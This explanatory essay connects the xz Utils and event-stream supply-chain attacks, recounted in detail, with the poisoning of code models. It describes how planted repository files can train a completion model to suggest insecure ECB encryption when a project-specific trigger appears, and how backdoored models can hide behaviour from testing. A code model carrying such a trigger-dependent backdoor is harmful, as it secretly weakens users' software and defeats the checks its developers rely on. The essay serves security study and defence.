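# What Open-Source Supply-Chain Compromises Suggest About the Poisoning of Code Models

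## What is a supply-chain compromise, and what does it mean to poison a code model?

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software they already trust and install. The attacker alters a program, or one of its components, where its developers write or publish it, and the victims then download the altered version themselves, often through a routine update. Open-source projects let anyone read their code and propose changes, so a stranger can carry out the attack slowly by offering help, earning the developers' trust and eventually receiving the right to publish.

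Two such cases have become standard references. *The event-stream vulnerability*, a case note by CNCF TAG Security, a security advisory group of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes the first. In 2018 a newcomer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, after a run of useful contributions, and shipped code written to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. In the second case, the attacker or attackers took several years to gain publishing rights to xz Utils, a set of compression tools common on Linux, and plant a backdoor, which came to light in March 2024, according to the same group's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*.

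Many programmers now work with code models, which are language models trained on source code to write, complete or edit programs. Much of that source code comes from public repositories. An attacker poisons a model's data by planting material in those repositories so that a model trained on it learns behaviour the attacker chose.

### How open-source code reaches a user

A project keeps its source code and a record of every change to it in a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Anyone can propose a change, but only a maintainer has the right to accept changes and publish releases. To publish a release, the maintainer packs a numbered version of the files into a release archive and uploads it, often to a registry, a public service from which programmers' tools download packages. JavaScript programmers mostly use the registry npm, and Python programmers use PyPI.

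Most users take the release and never look at the repository, and the two need not match. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reports that publishing on npm at the time took an account and a single command, and that npm did not require a link to a public repository. Both attacks above used the gap between release and repository. CNCF TAG Security found that the published copy of a helper package for event-stream contained code that its GitHub copy lacked, and *XZ Backdoor Attack*, by the security company Xygeni, reports that one part of the xz backdoor seemed to exist only in the release archives.

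Most programs need other packages, called dependencies, which the installer usually fetches automatically. Programmers list these in a configuration file and give each one an exact version or a range, such as "1.0 or any later compatible version". At installation, the package manager picks a version that fits, downloads it, and then does the same for that package's own dependencies, and so on. If the file gives a range, a new release can enter a program without anyone deciding to accept it. Developers can freeze every version in a lock file, but as Zimmermann and colleagues note, they then also miss security fixes until someone regenerates the file.

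An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose a chat program runs on five million computers:

```
chat program        (five million computers)
 └─ message-view    (displays messages)
     └─ text-wrap   (breaks long lines)
         └─ pad-width   (twenty lines of code, one maintainer)
```

The company behind the chat program chose message-view but not pad-width, which perhaps nobody there knows by name. If pad-width's maintainer publishes a malicious version 1.0.4, and text-wrap accepts any version in the 1.0 series, the company's tools may pick up 1.0.4 when they next build the program, and the automatic update will install it on all five million machines. In the npm ecosystem that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, every third-party package, however small, ran with the full privileges of the whole application, which outside a browser included access to files and the network.

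Real chains are wider than this one. Using data up to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that someone who installed an average npm package implicitly trusted 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. More recent counts vary widely with the method. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, took 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and found a mean of 30.9 direct and 52.8 indirect dependencies for npm, compared with 5.4 and 74.9 for Maven, the main registry for Java. The npm count includes packages that only developers need, so an ordinary user runs fewer. For Python, Arafat's popular projects had 6.1 indirect dependencies on average. *PyPitfall* (2025), which covers 378,573 packages and counts a package again each time it recurs in the tree, gives an average of 129.6.

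Whatever the right average is, the extremes matter more to an attacker. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that relatively few packages accumulate many dependents, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that highly popular packages often reached more than 100,000 others. An attacker needs to compromise only one of these packages, and some of them may look as unimportant as pad-width.

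### How a code model learns from public code

A code model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, its developers run it over a very large body of code and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, the parameters θ, to reduce the average surprise at what comes next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

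Here $x_n$ is the token at position $n$ in the training text. The loss does not distinguish good code from bad. If an insecure line regularly follows a certain context in the data, lowering the loss means raising the probability of that line in that context, which is what data poisoning exploits.

Fine-tuning follows pretraining and uses smaller, more specialised data, as Chen, Sun and colleagues explain in their 2024 review, *Security of Language Models for Code*. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, describes a small project to develop code completion for the language Pharo. The researchers filtered 748 GitHub repositories down to 415, from which they built a pretraining set to teach the syntax and structure of Pharo and a fine-tuning set that resembled realistic completion requests.

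General-purpose models need far more. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released the largest open collection, *The Stack v3*, in 2026. It contains over 110 terabytes of source code from 224 million GitHub repositories. The crawl, which finished in August 2025, took one snapshot of each repository's main branch, without its history. Hugging Face then removed files under restrictive licences, near-duplicates, machine-generated files and other clutter, and replaced personal data with placeholders. About 4.9 trillion tokens remained for training. None of the published filters tests whether the code is secure, and Hugging Face warns in the documentation that the dataset may contain malicious code.

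Companies rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how closely the big commercial models follow this recipe. But Nvidia and JetBrains trained models on earlier versions of The Stack, an open collection, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Research collections also use similar source material. *CIDR* (2026), which introduces a dataset of industrial code, describes the existing datasets it reviews as drawing exclusively on public open-source repositories.

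The same public file can also enter a model's training more than once, in different forms. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with metadata on some 192 million repositories. Screening left about 7.8 billion files, and cleaning and removing near-duplicates reduced these to 3.98 billion for broad pretraining. Classifiers then selected files with algorithmic content, totaling about 400 billion tokens, for a further round of pretraining. A pipeline turned some of those files into programming exercises, each with a task, an analysis, a solution and tests, for later training stages including fine-tuning. A planted file that passed the early filters might therefore also reach the later stages, though in rewritten form.

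A snapshot of a repository contains only what was there on the day of the crawl, so it leaves out a malicious line that someone removed the day before. Newer datasets increasingly include the whole history. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) ran a widely used deduplication script over the histories of several hundred repositories. Where the script kept one version of a file out of many, that version was the current one for only 40–52% of files. A training set built this way can still contain code that a project deleted years ago.

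### What a poisoned model does

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a programmer's choice of encryption settings. A programmer who encrypts data with the standard cipher AES has to choose a mode of operation. ECB mode splits the data into blocks and encrypts each one separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and an observer can see patterns. CBC mode avoids this. The attacker wants a code completion model to suggest ECB, but only in one particular project's files.

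The attacker first looks for text that marks the project's files and is rare elsewhere. For the repository sqlparse, the line `import sqlparse` will do. It has to stand near the top, because these completers read only the code above the cursor. Next the attacker prepares two groups of files:

- files with the marker, in which the encryption call uses ECB
- files without it, in which the same call uses CBC

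The attacker also writes files that use the same encryption library in ordinary ways, to preserve the model's accuracy on everything else, then puts all of the files into public repositories and waits for someone to train on them. A model that has learned the pattern suggests CBC to most programmers and ECB to those who work on the chosen project. In one experiment, on a code completer based on the early language model GPT-2, the probability that ECB was the top suggestion in the target's files rose from 0% to 73%, while ECB was almost never the top suggestion in other files.

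Each file the attacker prepared to teach the association is a poisoned example. The planted behaviour is the suggestion of ECB. The trigger is the input or context in which a poisoned model shows the planted behaviour, here an encryption call in a file that carries the marker. Not all poisoning needs such a narrow trigger. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) treats poisoning as any attempt to teach a model something wrong and reserves "backdoor" for poisoning that depends on a trigger. The word "backdoor" can mislead readers who know it from the xz case, where it was a piece of program code. In a model, it is a tendency spread over the parameters, so there is no such piece to find.

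Who supplies the trigger depends on how the model is used. An attacker who submits code to a model for review can write the trigger into that code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that gives harmless-sounding summaries of malicious functions when a trigger is present. In code completion, the victim types the input, so the attacker has to choose a trigger that will occur naturally in the victim's code.

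In both settings the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so an ordinary test before release will probably not reveal anything. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) makes this point about models that summarise code. Poisoned files also never have to run, because training uses only their text. Schuster and colleagues therefore kept their poisoned files syntactically correct but did not require them to work as programs. A malicious package, by contrast, does nothing until its payload, the part of the code that does what the attacker wants, runs on a victim's machine.

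### Three durations

Accounts of these attacks often call them "long" without saying which stretch of time they mean. Three durations need separate names. Suppose that someone attacks the invented package pad-width:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A stranger sends the maintainer a small, useful fix |
| 18 | The stranger, by now a maintainer, publishes the first release with malicious code |
| 21 | The attacker uses the malicious code for the first time |
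| 23 | An engineer notices something odd and publishes a warning |

Preparation time runs from the attacker's first contact with the project to the first release of malicious code, here 18 months. Dormancy and time to discovery both begin with that release. Dormancy lasts until the attacker first uses the planted code, here three months, and time to discovery lasts until public exposure, here five months. If the code is exposed before the attacker uses it, dormancy has no end point, and nobody can tell how long the attacker meant to wait.

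A long preparation time is evidence of an attacker's patience, but a long time to discovery may only mean that nobody looked. According to CNCF TAG Security, the malicious version in the event-stream case was available for almost two months in 2018. This is the time to discovery, and it doesn't show how long the attacker had prepared.

Poisoned training data involves an extra delay that the attacker does not control. After publication, the files have no effect until someone collects them, trains a model on them and puts it into use. Hugging Face finished its crawl for The Stack v3 in August 2025 and released the dataset in July 2026, so a file planted just before the crawl would have been there almost a year before any outside developer could train on that release.

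### The argument from precedent

Stephen Magill of Sonatype, a company that works on the security of software supply chains, has given a talk connecting the xz attack with the poisoning of training data. Set out in steps, the argument behind such comparisons is short:

1. Some attackers have invested years in corrupting public code that other people trust.
2. Public code is also training data for code models.
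3. So some attackers may invest years in corrupting training data.

The xz case supports the opening premise, and collections like The Stack v3 support the premise about training data. The conclusion is harder to assess, because "may" could mean only that a patient poisoning campaign is possible, which is almost trivially true. The more interesting claim is that the known compromises should noticeably raise our estimate of how likely such a campaign is, and supporting it requires evidence on two further points.

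Attackers may be less willing to poison a model than to put a backdoor in a package. A package backdoor gives its owner something fairly definite, access to the machines that run the package. A poisoner only raises the probability that some future model, trained on a date other people choose, will suggest a weak line of code, which a programmer may reject. An organisation prepared to pay for years of work on the package might not pay for years of work on the model. The best evidence of willingness is what real attackers do.

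The other is feasibility. The planted files have to survive selection, deduplication and filtering, and their effect on what the model writes has to survive all later training. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment, and that work is continuing. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks through pretraining data on models that act as agents.

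Together, the two points could undermine the "years" in the conclusion. In the package attacks, the attackers used the preparation time to gain publishing rights over somebody else's project. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* notes that there are minimal barriers to publishing or altering a public repository. If a few hundred new repositories are enough to poison a model, a willing and able attacker could have no reason to spend years preparing. Long preparation would help only if the attacker had to go through established projects, for instance because dataset builders prefer popular ones. Hugging Face does favor the repository with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, but only when choosing which of several near-identical files to keep.

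## How did the xz attacker gain control, and what did the backdoor do?

For most of its life, xz Utils had one maintainer, Lasse Collin. He designed the .xz file format with some helpers between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the tools without pay. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which package thousands of programs into a complete system, came to depend on xz Utils. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes a quiet repository with a single developer and about ten active people in the project's chat channel, and suggests that this helped make it a target.

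The project discussed patches on a public mailing list, so outsiders could reconstruct the takeover from the list and the repository. The programmer Russ Cox did so within three days of the disclosure, in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

### A helpful stranger and two impatient ones

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the list a small file that sets how text editors format the project's code. Another patch a month later fixed an apparent problem in the build process. Both patches, and those that followed over the next few months, look harmless even in hindsight. In February 2022 Collin merged the first change that carried Jia Tan's email address.

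The complaints began in April. Jia Tan had sent a new patch on the 19th, and three days later a "Jigar Kumar" wrote that patches waited for years on this list and that nobody should expect anything soon. This was an odd complaint to make on Jia Tan's behalf, since Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. Over the next two months the exchange went like this:

- 19 May: A "Dennis Ens" asks whether anyone still maintains the Java version of xz. Collin apologises for his slowness, says that his resources are too limited, and mentions that Jia Tan has helped him off the list and might have a bigger role in the future.
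- 27 May: Kumar complains that after a month the patch is no closer to acceptance.
- 7 June: Kumar tells Ens that there will be no progress without a new maintainer, because the current one has lost interest or no longer cares.
- 8 June: Collin answers that he has not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, have limited what he can do. He reminds the list that xz is "an unpaid hobby project".
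- 14 June: Kumar accuses Collin of choking the project and asks why he is waiting to change the maintainer.
- 21 June: Ens is sorry about Collin's mental health but adds that "the community desires more", and suggests that he hand over either the C version or the Java version.
- 22 June: Kumar asks Jia Tan, in front of everyone, why Jia Tan can't simply commit the patch.
- 29 June: Collin writes that Jia Tan is "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership is under way.

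Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, false identities that someone uses to pose as independent people. *Closing the Chain* (2025), which breaks three well-known incidents down into attack techniques, lists both as suspected sockpuppets. The journalist Brian Krebs, whom Cox cites, noticed that many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Przymus and Durieux counted 29 people active on the mailing list before this phase and eight newcomers during it, six of whom were active only then. But they found no direct links between Jia Tan and the other accounts, so the evidence for a coordinated group of sockpuppets is circumstantial.

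It is also hard to tell how much the pressure influenced Collin. Cox thinks it worked, and Collin did hand over more and more control after June. But Collin had already suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, when there had been little more on the list than one complaint from Kumar and a polite question from Ens. In another message, he wrote that he had been thinking for a long time about finding a co-maintainer. A tired maintainer with one capable volunteer might well have handed over control without the emails, though perhaps later.

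### What Jia Tan did with the new role

By September 2022, Jia Tan was telling the list what the next release would contain. In November, Collin set up a shared address for bug reports that reached both him and Jia Tan. On 30 December, Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository, so by then the account certainly had commit access, the right to change the project's code without going through Collin. Collin published version 5.4.1 in January 2023, and Jia Tan published the next version, 5.4.2, on 18 March. Przymus and Durieux put Jia Tan's first release in December 2022, but *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) gives the same version and month as Cox.

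Much of Jia Tan's work was legitimate. After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one and marked most of them "OK" in notes on the website of Tukaani, the project behind xz Utils. One of these was a large change to the decompression code, which Jia Tan wrote at Collin's request and Collin still considers good. Collin also noted ordinary problems with the work. He fixed a memory leak, reverted a change he disliked, and accepted some additions he found useless because Jia Tan kept insisting on them.

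Przymus and Durieux report that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translations than source code by volume. They suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied from other projects, because the translations covered so many languages. Such work keeps an account visibly active and attracts little scrutiny. Jia Tan wrote over 500 patches across several projects on GitHub. The review confirmed eight commits in xz Utils as malicious.

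Several changes from 2023 and early 2024 look like groundwork, though each had an ordinary explanation when it was made:

- In March 2023 Jia Tan became the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that bombards open-source programs with generated input to see whether they break.
- In June a "Hans Jansen" contributed code that lets the library choose the fastest version of a checksum function at startup. Collin reworked it and Jia Tan merged it.
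- In July Jia Tan switched this feature off in the OSS-Fuzz tests, citing a conflict with another testing tool.
- In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub and so gained control over it.

The backdoor later depended on Jansen's contribution. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether it was a genuine improvement by an unrelated person. Cox is more suspicious because Jansen had no other internet presence and returned in March 2024 to promote the malicious release.

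In March 2024, when the backdoor was already in a published release, Collin thought 21 to 30 days would be an appropriate disclosure period for the project's security bugs, but Jia Tan wanted to keep 90. Many honest maintainers prefer 90 days, but the longer period would also have let an attacker keep the backdoor secret for longer if whoever found it had followed the policy.

### How the backdoor worked

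On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository and published it in version 5.6.0 the next day. The attack required a place to hide the code, a way to get it into the finished library, a way to reach a program worth attacking from that library, and a way to stop anyone else from using the backdoor.

A compiled program in a source repository would have looked suspicious, so the attacker compressed and encrypted it and hid it in files disguised as test inputs, as Cox explains in a second article, *The xz attack shell script* (2024). A compression library needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it handles bad data, so anyone who opened one would have expected to see meaningless bytes. A note in the test folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many of the files were handmade and that no better source for them existed.

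These files do nothing until something unpacks them. The attacker used a build script for this, one of the auxiliary files that prepare source code for compilation. Projects like xz often include such scripts only in the release archive, so a script that was missing from the repository did not stand out. The archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained an altered version of a standard script. When a distribution compiled its package, the altered script found the test files and extracted another script from them. This second script continued only if the target was a 64-bit x86 Linux system, the compiler and linker were the usual GNU ones, and the build was for a Debian package or an RPM package, the format used by Fedora and Red Hat. It then added the attacker's compiled code to liblzma, the core library of xz Utils.

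A developer who compiled xz straight from the repository therefore got a clean library. Freund (2024), who disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suggests that the package check was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

The target was SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine. The program that receives these logins is called sshd and belongs to a separate project, OpenSSH, which doesn't use liblzma at all. The connection came from the distributions. Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu modify sshd so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, once it is running. For this purpose sshd loads the library libsystemd, which at the time loaded liblzma:

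```
sshd                (receives remote logins)
 └─ libsystemd      (tells systemd that sshd has started)
     └─ liblzma     (compression, from xz Utils)
         └─ the attacker's code
```

Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not modify sshd in this way, so there the code had no route to it.

Once loaded into sshd, the attacker's code still had to run and interfere with functions in other libraries. Jansen's contribution made both possible. It used GNU indirect functions, or ifunc, which let a library carry several versions of a function and pick one to suit the processor. The library picks by running a short piece of code while the program is starting up. At that point, the program's table of addresses for functions it borrows from libraries can still be changed. Shortly afterwards, the system makes the table read-only to prevent this kind of tampering. The attacker's code ran before that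 happened and replaced one address, so that when sshd checked an RSA signature, a common cryptographic proof of identity, it called the attacker's function instead of the real one.

This check runs before the user logs in, on data sent by the user's computer. According to Przymus and Durieux, the attacker's function looked inside the RSA key that the connecting computer presented. Only someone with a particular private key could produce the right content, and that person could run commands on the server before any login, or log in with any password. For everyone else, the function presumably passed the request to the normal check, as Freund inferred from a trace of one login.

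The key made the backdoor an "exclusive use backdoor", as sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit* calls it. A rival who learned of the backdoor could not have used it, and to an outsider who tried to log in, a compromised server would have seemed normal. The key also suggests that the attacker wanted to keep this access for some time.

### Five weeks of repairs and lobbying

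Jia Tan still needed people to install the malicious release, 5.6.0. On 26 February, Debian added it to its unstable branch, where new packages arrive first. The next day, Jia Tan began emailing Richard Jones, a Red Hat developer, to get it into Fedora 40.

On 29 February, a developer who had nothing to do with xz proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, as part of a series of changes to reduce its dependencies. The systemd project accepted the proposal on 5 March. The change would have removed the link between sshd and liblzma in every distribution that adopted the new libsystemd, and Cox thinks it would have defeated the attack. The attacker now had a reason to get the backdoored xz into the distributions quickly.

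The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew of this change in advance and sped up the schedule. The proposal came five days after the release of 5.6.0, so it can't have prompted that release. But developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January, which could have hurried the attacker. Those mentions are less likely to have started the final phase, since Przymus and Durieux date the first commit for the backdoor to 22 January.

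The hidden code also had a bug. On 4 March, errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory, began to appear in Red Hat's distributions. They pointed to the function where the backdoor started. Jia Tan committed a decoy fix on 8 March. The real fix came the next day, in new versions of the two malicious test files. Jia Tan said that the originals contained random data from one machine and that a constant seed would make them easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 was released the same day.

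What made the decoy believable, I suspect most readers of the project's log would say, is that real fixes surrounded it. 

Gentoo users reported crashes in xz 5.6.0, apparently caused by an ordinary mistake in the ifunc code. Jia Tan properly fixed it on 5 March.

The attacker needed an excuse each time they rewrote an old test file, so in version 5.6.1 they made the hidden script also search the test folder for additional files with further instructions. *The xz attack shell script* interprets this as an update mechanism, which would have let the attacker change the backdoor later by adding what looked like another test. This suggests that the attacker expected to be involved in more releases.

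Other signs suggest that the attacker had further plans. In late February a stray full stop in a build file disabled the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. This affected the xz command rather than liblzma, so it had no part in the SSH backdoor, and Cox could not tell what it was for. On 20 March Collin proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign that Collin acted in bad faith, but the position would have been useful to the attacker.

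The lobbying continued until the backdoor was exposed. On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to update to 5.6.1, and messages from several other unknown addresses supported the request. Debian updated on 27 March. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to update as well.

### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, says he is not a security researcher. Over several weeks, he noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time on machines running Debian's unstable branch, and that Valgrind reported errors in liblzma. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), he first thought an update had accidentally made the logins slower.

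Freund reported in his disclosure that a login attempt with a nonexistent username took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The hidden code spent most of the extra half second searching memory for the functions it needed.

The attacker had tried to make this kind of investigation difficult. The slowdown did not appear at first when Freund started sshd by hand, and the malicious code seemed to detect some debugging tools. He found conditions under which the code stayed inactive, recorded sshd running with and without it, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged. He first assumed that someone had compromised Debian's package, but then found the malicious script in the archives published by the xz project.

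Freund did not report the problem to xz because someone inside the project appeared to be responsible. He thought an intruder might have taken over the committer's computer, but considered this less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Freund alerted Debian and a private mailing list for distributions on 28 March, the day Jia Tan approached Ubuntu, and published his findings on 29 March.

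The backdoor had already shipped in Fedora's development branch and the Fedora 40 beta. Debian went back to an older version of xz. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin published clean releases on 29 May. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

Schneier points out in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* that xz Utils is on hundreds of millions of computers. The attacker could have reached only some of them, because the backdoor needed a particular kind of processor, a distribution that modified sshd, and an SSH server that the attacker could connect to. Even so, a great many servers would have been exposed if version 5.6.1 had made it into the stable versions of Debian and Red Hat.

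### How long the attack took

Cox's dates divide the attack into three stretches:

| Stretch | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First patch to first proof of commit access | 29 October 2021 to 30 December 2022 | 427 |
| Commit access to hidden files | 30 December 2022 to 23 February 2024 | 420 |
| Hidden files to public disclosure | 23 February to 29 March 2024 | 35 |

The attacker spent 847 days preparing before adding the hidden files, and the public learned of them 35 days later. The malicious release came one day after the files were added, so counting to and from the release, preparation time is 848 days and time to discovery is 34 days. Dormancy can't be measured because there is no known use of the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux put Jia Tan's whole involvement at 2.6 years, but the dates they list are 881 days apart, or 2.4 years.

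About half of the preparation came after Jia Tan had commit access. For the last 343 days before the malicious release, Jia Tan had also been publishing releases. Gaining trust therefore explains only part of the delay. The attacker may still have been writing the backdoor, waiting for the ifunc code to settle in, or letting people get used to releases from a new maintainer. Przymus and Durieux think the release was timed for upcoming versions of Red Hat and Debian. The public record fits all of these explanations.

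The attacker made over 500 patches in 848 days, or about four a week, and many were small. One person could have done this alongside another job, although the repository doesn't show how much work went into the backdoor itself.

### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. On the day of the disclosure, Jones, the developer whom Jia Tan had lobbied, wrote that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real names. James (2024) quoted that message on a Fedora mailing list and added that the GitHub user had also contributed to another project, libarchive, though not since November 2021. *Beneath the Mask* concludes from existing analyses that the deception probably extended well beyond xz and beyond this one persona.

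The most popular clue to Jia Tan's location was the time zone that each commit records from the author's computer. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) counted 676 of Jia Tan's commits in the zone eight hours ahead of universal time, which includes China, and 14 in zones two or three hours ahead, which include Finland and much of eastern Europe. One could read the 14 as slips by someone in Europe pretending to live in Asia, but two days later Colomar withdrew the clue as "a red herring" because Jia Tan had reapplied some of Collin's commits in a way that copied Collin's timestamps. Collin's review also gives "mundane explanations" for the odd time zones.

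The times of Jia Tan's commits are no more conclusive. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) notes that the commits tended to start at noon universal time. That would be eight in the morning on the US east coast in summer, but the pattern doesn't shift with American daylight saving time. In China it would be eight in the evening, when a volunteer with a day job might sit down to program. Anyone can also change a commit's recorded time before publishing it.

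The same column notes that the commits for 5.6.0, 5.6.1 and the Valgrind fix came at unusual hours, and suggests that a second programmer might have shared the account. But one person hurrying to repair a failing backdoor would also have worked at unusual hours.

A government is an obvious suspect, since the operation took years, brought in no money along the way and aimed at secret access to servers. But a criminal group or a gifted individual could also have been responsible, since either could have sold such access for a lot of money. The quality of the work is also inconclusive. The design was clever, but the code slowed down logins and caused Valgrind errors, and sec.today's article calls the operation patient but "somewhat clumsily executed".

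The attacker has still not been publicly identified. Collin's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, names no culprit, and his promised article on how the backdoor got into the releases is taking much longer than he expected. Mastronardi (2026), in *Half a Second*, a book posted online that July, says that the operator has never been identified, though FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (2026) warns that the book was probably written by AI. The attacker's budget and purpose therefore also remain unknown, and they would be the best evidence of whether the same people would ever have considered a code model worth poisoning.

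## How did the event-stream takeover work?

The person who took over event-stream in 2018 seems to have needed one email to get the right to change the project's code, while the xz attacker worked for more than a year before getting that right on xz.

Dominic Tarr, who had 422 packages on npm, wrote event-stream in 2011. It is a set of tools for processing data piece by piece as it arrives. In Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, a podcast interview recorded soon after the attack, Tarr said that he had replaced it with a better library of his own within about a year, and later with a different design. Event-stream became popular only after that, when the build tool Gulp used it in its documentation. By 2018 it had between 1.5 and 2 million downloads a week, but Tarr had not changed its features for five years and mostly ignored it.

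Then someone using the name right9ctrl emailed Tarr. Tarr recalls that the sender found event-stream useful and offered to spend a few hours a week maintaining it. Nobody had offered before, and Tarr gladly accepted. When developers asked him why in a GitHub (2018) thread about the attack, he answered that the stranger "said he wanted to maintain the module, so I gave it to him". He added that he got nothing from maintaining it and had not used it for years.

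According to CNCF TAG Security, right9ctrl made useful contributions before the handover. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) places them after the handover, which fits Tarr's own memory better. If the paper is right, Tarr had no earlier work on event-stream by which to judge right9ctrl.

### Harmless releases first, then the payload

An earlier feature request gave the attacker an excuse to add code. In 2015 a user had asked whether event-stream could include a "flatmap" function, which turns each item in a stream into several and merges the results, and Tarr had replied that he would accept one. Grander and Tal (2018), in *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*, speculate that right9ctrl found this exchange and planned the attack around it.

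The analysis by Arvanitis and colleagues and npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) supply the main dates, and Grander and Tal fill in the steps between them:

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | An npm user called "Antonio Macias" publishes a new package, flatmap-stream, which is harmless |
| 5 September | right9ctrl publishes event-stream 3.3.5, after a few small improvements |
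| 9 September | right9ctrl publishes event-stream 3.3.6, which depends on flatmap-stream |
| 16 September | right9ctrl publishes event-stream 4.0.0, which no longer depends on flatmap-stream |
| 5 October | flatmap-stream 0.1.1 appears on npm, with the payload |
| 20 November | A developer publicly reports the malicious code |
| 26 November | npm removes flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 |

The order of the releases made the attack harder to detect. A careful user who inspected flatmap-stream on 9 September would have found only a working flatmap function, because the attacker added the payload 26 days later, in version 0.1.1. Event-stream 3.3.6 accepted any compatible version of flatmap-stream, so new installations could pick up 0.1.1 without another change to event-stream.

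By then event-stream's current source had contained no reference to flatmap-stream for almost three weeks. Version 4.0.0 had its own flatmap code, and the project's history looked as if a maintainer had tried a dependency and then decided to do without it. But many programs never moved to 4.0.0. Under npm's numbering convention, a change in the first number means that existing programs may break, so a program set to accept 3.3.5 or any compatible version would install 3.3.6 but not 4.0.0. Wayne points out in *STAMPing on event-stream* that programmers who used event-stream directly would probably notice 4.0.0 and switch to it, while those who received event-stream through another package would get 3.3.6 and might not know they had it.

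Some accounts give other dates. CNCF TAG Security puts the release with flatmap-stream on 4 September, when right9ctrl was still making harmless updates. Arvanitis and colleagues write in their abstract that a user announced the vulnerability on 5 October, but their timeline gives that as the date of the payload and 20 November as the date of the report. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* (2018) says the dependency went undetected for two and a half months, which is about right counting from 9 September, when flatmap-stream was still harmless.

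The public report came 46 days after the payload was released. The preparation time is less certain because nobody has published the date of right9ctrl's email. Arvanitis and colleagues place it between 5 August and 4 September, so the attacker took 31 to 61 days to get from first contact to malicious release, compared with 848 days for xz. Grander and Tal think the attack probably took months to prepare, which could also be true, since the attacker must have studied the target before writing to Tarr.

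### A payload for one program

The target was Copay, a bitcoin wallet made by the payments company BitPay. Copay's developers had not chosen event-stream. Wayne traced how they came to have it:

```
Copay                       (bitcoin wallet)
 └─ npm-run-all             (runs build commands)
     └─ ps-tree             (lists running processes)
         └─ event-stream
             └─ flatmap-stream
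```

These tools build the app, so malicious code in flatmap-stream would run on a developer's machine, not on a customer's phone. The attacker needed three stages to reach the phone.

The first stage sat at the end of flatmap-stream's minified file, a copy of the code shrunk onto one line. When a developer runs a build command, npm gives every tool involved the description of the package being built. The first stage read this description and used it as a key to decrypt text hidden in a file disguised as test data. Copay's description, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", was the right key. The decryption failed with any other description, and Aha!'s *event-stream vulnerability explained* notes that the code caught and ignored the error.

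The decrypted text was the second stage. It continued only if the build command's name began with "build:" and ended with "-release". The commands that produced the Android, iOS and desktop versions of Copay had names of this form. The second stage then decrypted a third stage and added it to a file in a barcode library that Copay included in its app. When the build finished, the second stage restored the file and its timestamps, so the developer's copy looked untouched.

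The third stage ran inside the finished app, on the customer's device. It ignored accounts on bitcoin's test network and looked for wallets holding at least 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash, a related currency. It sent their account details to a server in Kuala Lumpur and replaced the function that fetches a wallet's private keys with one that also sent the keys there. Arvanitis and colleagues write that the code sent account details regardless of balance, but the decoded program that Aha! reproduces sends them only when the balance meets the threshold, as npm reported.

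The attacker gave up many other targets for this precision. The malicious code ran in thousands of other projects, where it could have stolen passwords or other secrets, but it did no harm there. Because it acted on fewer machines, fewer people had a chance to notice it.

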